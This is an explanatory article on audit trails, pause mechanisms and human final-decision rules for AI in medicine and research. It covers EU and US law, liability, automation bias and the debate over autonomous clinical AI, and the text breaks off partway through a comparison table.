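# Audit trails, pause mechanisms and human final decisions as safety requirements for AI in research and health

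## The three requirements and the settings they would apply to

Audit trails, pause mechanisms and human final decisions are three safety requirements that people often propose together for artificial intelligence in science and medicine. An audit trail records what an AI system did. A pause mechanism lets people stop the system. A rule of human final decision gives a person the last word on some matter, however good the system is. In autumn 2025, Sam Illingworth, a professor at Edinburgh Napier University, called for audit trails, "pause and scrutiny", and tasks on which humans always decide in a letter to the editor of the journal *Nature*, *Take the time to ensure that AI is safe*.

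The letter is part of a wider position that Illingworth calls Slow AI, which holds that people should sometimes build and use AI more deliberately, even when they could go faster. *Slow AI* (Illingworth, 2026) argues for this using the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl reactor fire in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the Cumbrian hills, and government scientists told farmers that restrictions on selling their animals would last a few weeks. The scientists had based their models on lowland clay, which locks caesium in, and they treated the farmers' knowledge of their own soil as anecdote. The hills are acidic peat, so the caesium kept moving through the grass into the sheep, and on some farms the restrictions lasted more than two decades.

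No AI was involved, so the analogy is loose, but medicine has the same problem when a model works where it was built and fails elsewhere. Illingworth also describes a case from research, in which more than a hundred invented citations in 51 papers got past peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. This example both supports and weakens the argument for human oversight, since peer review is already a form of human scrutiny.

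The requirements would fall partly on developers, who build AI systems, and partly on deployers, the hospitals, laboratories and companies that use them. Deployers work under different conditions. A hospital has a patient waiting, while a laboratory can often discard a bad run and start again, losing some time and materials. A drug factory already follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding quality rules for making medicines, so its staff were keeping records and signing off on work long before they used AI.

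### What the words can mean

Each of the three phrases can stand for arrangements that have little in common, some of them cheap and some very demanding.

People use "audit trail" for anything from a label to a complete history. A provenance label shows that a machine made a text, an image or a result. A true audit trail is a time-stamped record, protected against alteration, of what the system received, produced and did, and of what people then did with it. Readers who see a label know to be careful, but an investigator can't use it to find out which version of the software ran or whether a doctor changed its answer. Illingworth (2025), in *The Case for Slow AI in Academic and Policy Engagement*, recommends that academics who use AI tools keep brief logs of what they shared with the system, when and why. These logs record more than a label but less than an audit trail, since they leave out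 the system's output, and they depend on the user remembering to write them.

"Pause" is vaguer still. It can mean a slower roll-out, where a hospital tries a system on a small scale for some months before relying on it. It can mean holding a single action until someone approves it. Or it can mean suspending a deployed system, wholly or for some tasks, until someone has resolved a problem. The pause that Illingworth recommends to academics is closest to a hold. Before sending a briefing to policymakers, a team takes less than ten minutes to check for hidden assumptions and for words that might confuse a non-specialist. The team doesn't have to switch anything off. Suspending a system is much harder for a hospital, because it needs another way to do the work in the meantime.

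A final-decision rule requires a named, qualified person to decide before an AI output takes effect. The person might comply by reading the output and signing it, or by studying the case afresh and forming a judgement before comparing it with the machine's. The paperwork can look identical. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm in Tallinn, starts from this difficulty in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which presents an economic model of liability. He points out that a regulator can observe that a company assigned and trained someone to oversee a system, but that it is much harder to observe whether that person could really overrule it. Bauer adds that this ability decays precisely when the system is good, presumably because a good system gives its overseer little practice. The usual word for this loss of a person's own skill after relying on AI is deskilling.

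Another reading arguably fits the wording of the *Nature* letter best. "Tasks on which humans always decide" could mean a list of reserved tasks, such as withdrawing life support, with any suitable arrangement allowed for other tasks. This is a narrower demand than requiring a human signature on every AI output, and someone could easily accept it and reject the broader one.

### One scan, and one experiment

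Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that reports on 200 chest X-rays a day and gets 10 of them wrong. The wrong reports look much like the right ones. In one of today's wrong reports, the tool describes a normal chest for a man with a cough who has a small shadow near the top of his left lung.

With a provenance label, the man's report includes a line stating that software wrote it. His family doctor may read the report a little more warily, but won't learn anything about the shadow from the label. With a full audit trail, the hospital keeps the image, the software version, the output and its time, and a record of who opened the report and what they changed. Neither measure helps the man on the day of his scan. But if another doctor finds a tumour eight months later, the hospital can use the audit trail to establish whether the tool missed the shadow or a radiologist removed the tool's warning,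 which would call for different remedies.

The effect of a pause on him depends on which kind the hospital chose. Under a slow roll-out, the tool might still be running silently while radiologists read his scan as they always have. With a hold, his report waits in a queue until a radiologist releases it, which gives him a chance of a correction but also makes the other 199 patients wait. The hospital would suspend the tool only if someone had already noticed a problem. For example, the tool may have missed more shadows since the hospital bought a new X-ray machine in March. Such a change in a system's performance after deployment, caused by new patients, equipment or software, is called drift. If the hospital spots the drift and suspends the tool before the man arrives, he gets the fallback, probably a radiologist with 200 more scans to read than the day before.

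The third requirement is that a human makes the final decision. A radiologist can meet a weak form of this rule by opening the tool's report, seeing "normal", glancing at the image and signing. Looking at the image first, with the tool's answer hidden, gives the radiologist a better chance of seeing a shadow the tool missed, but the hospital then saves little or none of the reading time it bought the tool to save.

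The same requirements look different in a laboratory. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal, using software and sometimes equipment. A biochemist might ask one to find the conditions under which an enzyme works best. The agent would read some papers, pick 96 combinations of temperature and acidity, order the chemicals, send instructions to a robot that fills the test plates, read the results and plan the next round. A label on the final graph would show only that an AI planned the work. An audit trail would have to include the papers the agent opened, each instruction it sent to the robot, and each change the biochemist made to the plan. A slow roll-out might let the agent propose experiments for a few months before it may run any. A hold might apply before it spends money or starts the robot. Suspending the agent halfway through a run could ruin the plates,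 but this would seldom be dangerous unless the robot was handling something toxic or infectious.

A requirement that humans make the final decision is harder to apply to the laboratory agent than to the X-ray tool, because it is less clear what counts as the decision. The X-ray tool produces one report for each scan, which a person can sign or refuse. The agent takes perhaps several hundred small steps, nearly all of them trivial. A biochemist who had to approve every step might as well do the experiment by hand, but one who approves only the overall plan has no say over the step where the agent misreads a concentration. So before the requirement can work in the laboratory, someone has to choose which decisions matter enough to need human approval.

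### Checking each case and watching the whole system

Case-by-case review means that a person checks each output before anyone acts on it, as the radiologist does when signing the man's report. Engineers and lawyers often call this having a "human in the loop". System-level oversight, or "human on the loop", means that people watch how a system performs over many cases and can restrict or stop it. An example is a colleague who compares last month's reports with later diagnoses and can switch the tool off.

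Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match these arrangements to risk. They want a human in the loop when the stakes are medium or high, as when an AI system screens volunteers for a clinical trial and a researcher confirms each selection. They reserve the human on the loop for low-risk work, such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in a trial. The system passes on the reports it cannot handle, such as those where it is unclear whether the drug caused the problem. They also describe a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over a system and its aims. But in their clinical example, that person approves, modifies or rejects the system's recommendations about trial safety, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop.

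In the side-effects example, the people on the loop step in when the system flags a difficulty, but it can flag only the difficulties it detects. The X-ray tool gave the man with the cough a clean report. If it attached no warning to that report, a hospital that reviewed only flagged scans would never look at his. To find errors like this, the hospital also has to check a sample of the unflagged reports or follow patients up later.

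Case-by-case review has its own weaknesses, which come from the reviewer. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bauer cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, each working both with and without AI assistance. Of the errors they made with assistance, 45.5% were attributable to automation bias. This figure does not show whether the clinicians made more or fewer errors with the AI, which a hospital would want to know before making a decision.

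Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. Both failings show up in a reviewer's overrides, the decisions to set aside an AI output, which may be right or wrong. Suppose the radiologist checking the X-ray tool corrects 6 of the day's 10 wrong reports and wrongly overturns 2 of the 190 right ones. Patients then receive 6 wrong reports instead of 10. If she wrongly overturns 8 right ones, they receive 12, more than if the hospital had used the tool's reports without her review. Because right reports outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, even slight distrust of the tool can cancel out much of the benefit of her corrections.

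### What counts as high-risk in the European Union

In the European Union, parts of all three requirements are already law, although the main duties do not apply yet. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and requires disclosure for some others. It sets heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for rather than how accurate it is.

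A system can enter the class in two ways. One is through product law. *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. These products include medical devices. To be high-risk, the product must also need an assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that gives doctors information for a diagnosis normally needs one under EU device law, so the chest X-ray tool would be high-risk.

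A system can also be classed as high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Most of these are unrelated to medicine; the National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The few health entries include systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A developer can avoid this classification under Article 6(3) by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. Adding a person to the process is not enough. Bauer reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, open for consultation until 23 June 2026, a system stays high-risk if the person cannot actually overturn its output.

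The Act mostly doesn't cover research, because it exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The enzyme agent would either be exempt or, if it were a general commercial product, probably match nothing on the high-risk lists. For AI in a drug factory, GMP rules matter most.

FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists the main duties for high-risk systems: risk management, quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment. Logging corresponds to the audit trail. Human oversight includes the power to stop a system, because Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stop them and can disregard or override their outputs.

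None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission's earlier *EU AI Act implementation timeline* had them starting in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products (Annex I). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Bauer gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, and the European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* confirms both.

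| Rule | Example in health | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | A chatbot that drafts patient leaflets | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | Software that sorts emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | The chest X-ray tool | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

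This sequence makes provenance labels, the weakest version of the first requirement, compulsory well before the full record. A leaflet-writing chatbot that was on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark its text as machine-made by 2 December 2026. The developer of the X-ray tool has until August 2028 to meet the Act's logging duty.

The European Commission had asked for more time because two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed an August 2025 deadline for writing the technical standards. The standards are voluntary, but they set out what companies should do and what authorities should check. Without them, a hospital's supplier would have to guess what counts as adequate logging or oversight. Some details for medical devices are also still undecided. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission must adopt delegated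 acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the Act, on the systems that Article 6(1) covers.

During the delay, hospitals are still covered by device law and much of ordinary liability law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. Bauer notes that the directive brings duties to disclose evidence, and that courts may presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A good audit trail could presumably help either the company or the claimant in such a case. Bauer thinks that until late 2027, whether there is a capable human behind an AI product will depend mainly on contracts, though even they may not settle it.

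### Where opinion divides

People hold broadly three views on whether these requirements should be compulsory. Some think that a qualified person must make the final decision whenever an AI output could affect a patient. This view is common among patients too. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, a study of AI support for medication reviews, one participant with dementia insisted that "the final say should never be left with the AI".

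Others think that compulsory human review makes care worse or slower. Even Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour review for risky uses, accept that it can cause delays in a medical emergency. They also cite a warning from Ranisch and colleagues (2024) that putting a person in the loop can create a "moral crumple zone", where clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began in an opaque system.

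The remaining view is that oversight should cover the whole system rather than each decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green (2022), who argued that people cannot oversee government algorithms in the way policies expect, and that institutions should take over as the main safeguard.

These camps differ partly about values, such as how much it matters that a human is accountable for a diagnosis, but much of the dispute is about facts. They disagree on whether patients get fewer than ten wrong reports a day when a radiologist checks all 200 scans, and whether the hospital could organise her work so that she catches more of the errors. They also disagree on whether anyone reading the audit trail would notice that the tool had begun to miss shadows in March, whether the hospital could then switch it off without harming the patients in the queue, and what all this would cost and who should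 pay.

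## The view that a qualified person must make the final decision

Doctors' organisations are the most prominent defenders of this view. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, adopted policies that treat AI as an assistant and reject it as an independent decision-maker. "AI has enormous potential in healthcare, but it cannot replace physician judgment," its chief executive, John Whyte, said in the announcement. In November the AMA also ruled out medical licences for AI, as its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains.

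The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly argued in a 2024 position paper that AI should complement, not replace, the reasoning of doctors and other clinicians. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, revised its statement on AI in 2025. The association wants a physician to stay involved in clinical decisions and keep authority over them.

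Politicians have begun to use similar words about AI in general. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was warning about AI that improves itself without human direction. A country could keep that kind of control without requiring radiologists to sign reports, so his statement lends the doctors' view some moral support but doesn't settle much about who should make final decisions in hospitals.

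The AMA's position is also less absolute than it sounds. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI agents in medicine. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, the framework is based on the idea in that title. If a system can earn authority, a person can presumably give some up. An association of doctors has an obvious interest in rules that keep doctors necessary, which is a reason to look at its arguments closely but not to think them wrong.

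### Context, consent and someone to answer

The most common argument is that a doctor knows things about the patient that the system doesn't. Whyte argues that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". The X-ray tool reported the scan of the man with the cough as normal, but it had only the image. His family doctor may know that he smoked for thirty years and has lost weight since the spring, and might order a CT scan because of that history.

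But the radiologist signs the report, not the family doctor. She sees the image and perhaps two lines on a referral form, so she may have hardly more information about the man than the tool has. The argument from context is therefore strong for decisions close to the patient, such as whether to investigate further or start treatment, but much weaker as a reason to have someone sign every output that leads up to those decisions.

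A doctor can have the final decision but lack the information to make it well. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an example from the AMA in which a system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information the system used. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls for more transparency, so that doctors receive enough information to make sound decisions with these tools. That information may include the data sources and a grading of the medical evidence.

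Another argument is that patients have a claim to human judgement, however accurate the machine is. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, base this claim on consent. They argue that a patient undergoes a medical act when software analyses their data and produces a diagnosis, so the patient's right to know about the analysis, refuse it or ask for a human review is an ordinary part of medical consent.

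Brown and Yamoah's main example is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where clinics use software called CAD4TB to read chest X-rays. Its main attraction is that it works where there is no radiologist. In an early study, it had an 84% chance of rating a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. Brown and Yamoah object that nobody tells patients that software read their X-ray or how often it errs, and that patients have no formal way to ask a clinician to check. A patient whom the software wrongly clears goes home untreated and may infect others.

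A right to ask for a human decision is much weaker than a rule that a human must always decide. If 200 patients have X-rays in a day and 3 ask for a review, the radiologist reads 3 scans under the right and all 200 under the rule. Consent supports the right more directly than the rule, because a patient can waive a right but not a rule that binds the hospital. The appeal to consent also leaves a hard question about what to do in a rural Tanzanian clinic where the alternative to the software may be no reading at all.

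Unlike the argument from context, this one does not depend on whether human review reduces errors. Someone who thinks a patient should be told he has cancer by a person who has looked at the evidence can still think so after learning that the software is slightly better at finding it. But they do have to say how many extra errors they would accept to keep a person in that role. In the X-ray example, a distrustful radiologist raised the number of wrong reports from 10 a day to 12. Many people might accept that, but probably fewer would accept a rise to 30.

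The last argument is that someone must answer for mistakes. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and a patient can sue a doctor or ask for an explanation, but none of this works on software. Brown and Yamoah observe that accountability usually falls on whoever made the decision. A clinician who reviews and endorses an output answers for it, but if nobody reviews it, it becomes unclear who is accountable, and the patient may have no remedy. Some doctors openly accept this responsibility. At an AMA panel that Medical Economics covered, a speaker told physicians who use AI that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

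### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how developers design high-risk systems, and aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is not quite a requirement that a human make the final decision, though people often cite it as one. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. The developer may build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

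Article 14(4) lists what the design must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Item | What an overseer must be able to do | What the item does not require |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | That overseers catch any particular share of errors |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | A way of working that prevents it, such as reading the scan before seeing the tool's answer |
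| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A full account of how the system reached it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | That anyone consider doing so for each output |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Another way of treating patients after the halt |

For the X-ray tool, item (d) is the closest to a final-decision rule. A radiologist must be able to reject the report on the man with the cough, but the item doesn't oblige her to open it. As Bauer puts it, Article 14 requires that a human be able to override, not that a human be present. A hospital could in principle let the tool send its reports straight to family doctors while a radiologist monitored its overall performance and stepped in when something looked wrong.

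Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for medicine.

A related provision, Article 26, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't specify that an overseer of medical AI must be a doctor. But it also requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions for use, which may indirectly create a true final-decision rule. If the instructions for the X-ray tool state that a radiologist must confirm every report, the hospital has to arrange for that. However, the developer chose this rule and can change it in the next version if the authorities that assess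 medical devices agree.

### The right to object to a purely automated decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes nearer to requiring a human decision. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such a decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For decisions based on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. An organisation can normally use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

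If the man were sent home because of a report produced with no human involvement, Article 22 would probably apply, since the report affects whether he gets treatment. The hospital would then need his explicit consent or a suitable law. Article 22 would not apply if a radiologist reviewed the report, which gives hospitals a strong reason to include that review.

A person can meet this requirement by signing whatever the machine produces. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by insisting that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions and that it supplied only a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly"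 on it. If a court extended this reasoning from credit to medicine, the output of an X-ray tool that hospital staff almost always follow might count as the decision, even if a person signed it.

The GDPR still does not require a human to make the final decision in every case. With the patient's explicit consent, a hospital can let the software decide first and provide a human only when the patient objects. That helps a patient who suspects a mistake, but the man with the cough has no reason to object, because according to his report he is well.

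### American laws on insurers and therapists

In the United States, the rule has spread fastest in health insurance. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, and many use software to process the requests. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to keep using the software but bars it from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

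The law deliberately lets software approve a hip replacement but not refuse one. A wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, so legislators required a human decision for refusals. A similar rule for the X-ray tool, covering only its dangerous answers, would still send the radiologist most of the scans, because the dangerous answer is "normal", which is also by far the tool's most common one.

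Texas and Maryland followed with their own versions in autumn 2025, Nebraska in January 2026 and Arizona in July 2026. Small differences in wording matter. Nebraska's law prevents an algorithm from being the sole basis for a denial, which an insurer can satisfy by adding a person who agrees with the algorithm. The Texas law bars automated systems from making adverse decisions "wholly or partly". Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement. All of these laws depend on what the doctor does before signing, and a doctor can sign a batch of denials in seconds.

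The AMA has pressed for such laws for some time. In its 2023 principles, as it describes them, it asked that insurers' systems "not eliminate human review of individual circumstances". In its June 2026 policy, the AMA, the leading advocate of physician review, also asks for people to monitor the systems themselves, through regular audits of insurers' AI tools and extra audits when the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly.

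Illinois chose a different model for mental health in a law that took effect in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law reserves both the final decision and the therapeutic conversation for people, which is close to the "tasks on which humans always decide" that Illingworth proposed in *Nature*.

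These laws have gaps. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Such plans cover most Americans who have insurance through a job, and federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance rules. Private plans within Medicare, the federal programme for older people, instead follow a federal rule that requires a physician or other suitable professional to review denials on medical grounds.

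The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law to displace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the insurance and therapy laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the AMA was still asking state governments, as well as Congress, for new AI legislation.

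### When the nearest person takes the blame

The argument from accountability depends on the person who signs being the right person to hold responsible. The standard reason for doubting this is the moral crumple zone, the problem that Ranisch and colleagues warned of. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame as the nearest human to the accident, but may have had little control over what happened.

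Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* illustrates this with a 2018 crash in Arizona. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

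The example is imperfect because the driver had some control, and could probably have braked if they had been watching the road. Htin argues that attention fades when someone has to watch a machine that nearly always works, and that Uber designed a job that assumed it wouldn't fade. On that reading, both the driver and the company were at fault, and the law pursued them very unequally.

A radiologist who checks the X-ray tool is in a similar position, because that tool is also nearly always right. Htin describes a further bind, giving the example of social workers who rely on predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. An audit trail could make this problem worse for the radiologist, because an override leaves a conspicuous entry under her name.

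Htin uses a classic American test of negligence to show where the law gets into difficulty. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that a careful second reading costs a hospital €15 in a radiologist's time and would catch one missed tumour in every 500 scans, and that each missed tumour does €100,000 worth of harm. The expected harm is €100,000 ÷ 500, or €200 a scan. This is far more than €15, so a hospital that skips the reading is negligent. Now suppose that the hospital bought the tool because it detects faint patterns that no radiologist can see. A radiologist can't verify those findings, however much the hospital spends. Htin describes the burden as approaching infinity, in which case nobody is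 negligent under the formula. Htin warns that in practice courts may rely on hindsight and reason that, since the patient was harmed, someone must have been careless.

Htin would still leave the final decision with a person, but would consider a hospital negligent if it gave a reviewer that job without the training, information and working arrangements needed to do it. A developer would have to show that people can actually oversee its system. The final decision would then be a duty of the hospital and the developer as much as of the reviewer.

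### The AMA's division of responsibility

The AMA made a similar reply in an issue brief published at the end of October 2026, which gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) describes the principle as holding accountable whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

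In November the association called for legislation based on this, as Bettelheim describes. Physicians who use a tool as intended would have legal protection when it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers or technology vendors that make doctors use a particular AI product would be liable for the harm its errors cause. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the October framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. A developer can use these clauses to make a hospital pay for the developer's own errors.

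The scheme seems sensible when applied to the man with the cough. If the tool missed the shadow on his scan because the developer had trained it on too few early tumours, the developer should pay. If the hospital required radiologists to use the tool and gave them forty seconds a scan, the hospital should pay. If the tool flagged the shadow and the radiologist removed the warning without looking, she is at fault.

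The scheme is hard to reconcile with the argument it is meant to defend. Doctors argued that a physician should make the final decision partly because a physician will answer for it. The AMA now asks that physicians keep the decision and that others answer when the tool fails. That may well be fair. But if a developer can answer for its errors through insurance and the courts, a patient can hold someone responsible without a doctor's signature on every output, and accountability is no longer a reason to require the signature. The physician is still responsible for her own judgement, and that responsibility matters most when she has exercised that judgement.

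A final-decision rule can also help a developer avoid liability. Bettelheim cites a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement gave doctors the final authority over medical decisions that the AMA wants them to have.

Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most American states health-care providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Anderson also describes "a standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. But Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company that is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. If such insurance becomes normal, a patient harmed by an AI decision could claim against an insured company,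 whether or not a doctor had approved the decision.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier to claim against developers. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that makes a defective product is liable even if it was not careless. It can also be liable for faults that appear after the sale if they come from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. That could matter if the X-ray tool began to miss shadows after the hospital changed its equipment.

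If the man sues the developer, he has to show that the tool was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Once he has presented a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. In technically complex cases, the court can also presume a defect, the causal link or both, but only if proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure and he shows that what the court would presume is likely. The developer can rebut the presumption, for instance with logging data, as Htin suggests.

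The directive also weakens the crumple zone. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to the harm, the developer is still fully liable to the patient, though it may then seek a contribution from the other party. A radiologist's careless signature would not reduce what the developer owes the man. The developer also cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a licence that left the final decision to doctors, like the one in Alabama, would not protect it in the same way.

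The final-decision rule might still help the company indirectly, by affecting what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider how the developer presented it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A developer that sold the X-ray tool "for confirmation by a radiologist" can argue that a 5% error rate is acceptable because a radiologist checks the results. The same rate would be harder to defend in a tool that issued reports without human review. The court may therefore have to ask whether the developer could realistically expect the radiologist to catch the errors.

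The directive does little for a patient with a claim against a hospital or doctor. National law governs those claims, and the patient usually has to prove carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no successor has been proposed. A European patient will therefore often find it easier to pursue the company that made a tool than the hospital that gave its radiologist forty seconds to check the result.

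## The view that compulsory human review makes care worse or slower

Critics of requiring a physician to make the final decision doubt that her review does more good than harm. She may replace the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and patients may have to wait for her or go untreated because there is no reviewer.

The most discussed recent case for this view is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion essay in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal. Ezekiel Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla.

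### The argument in the JAMA essay

The essay starts from the claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: questioning patients, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The claim does not cover surgery or childbirth. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), it also excludes radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. The essay therefore does not support letting the chest X-ray tool work unsupervised today, though its reasoning would apply to a later tool that clearly outperformed radiologists.

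Emanuel and his co-authors next argue that where AI alone consistently beats doctors alone, a doctor working with the AI does worse than the AI by itself. They rely on pooled studies of people working with AI, the largest covering 106 experiments, and offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of the relevant studies and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, as in endoscopists who had grown used to AI help with colonoscopies. The gap will widen if AI keeps improving while doctors get worse. They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, "maybe many", medical workflows by 2030.

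Emanuel explained the mechanism to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*: if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. The arithmetic is simple. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of wrong reports that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right reports that she wrongly overturns. Her review reduces errors only if

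*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

The radiologist corrects 6 of the X-ray tool's 10 wrong reports and overturns 2 of the 190 right ones, so *c* is 60% and *w* is about 1%. If those rates stayed the same, her review would add more errors than it removed once the tool's error rate fell below about 1.7%. At Emanuel's 0.1%, the tool alone would make one error in 1,000 scans, and her review would raise that to about 11.

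This calculation assumes that she keeps overturning reports at the same rate even as the tool improves, although she might learn to trust it more. It also treats all errors as equally serious. Wrongly overturning a "normal" report may lead to an unnecessary CT scan, while accepting a wrong one may let a tumour grow for another eight months. A hospital could reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed tumour.

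### What the comparisons measured

The first step in the essay's argument depends on head-to-head comparisons. The table lists the main ones, with figures from epocrates and from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

| Task | AI | Doctors | How the doctors worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% | By typed chat with actors |
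| Ranking the right diagnosis first in published puzzle cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 cases | From the written case, with no reference material |
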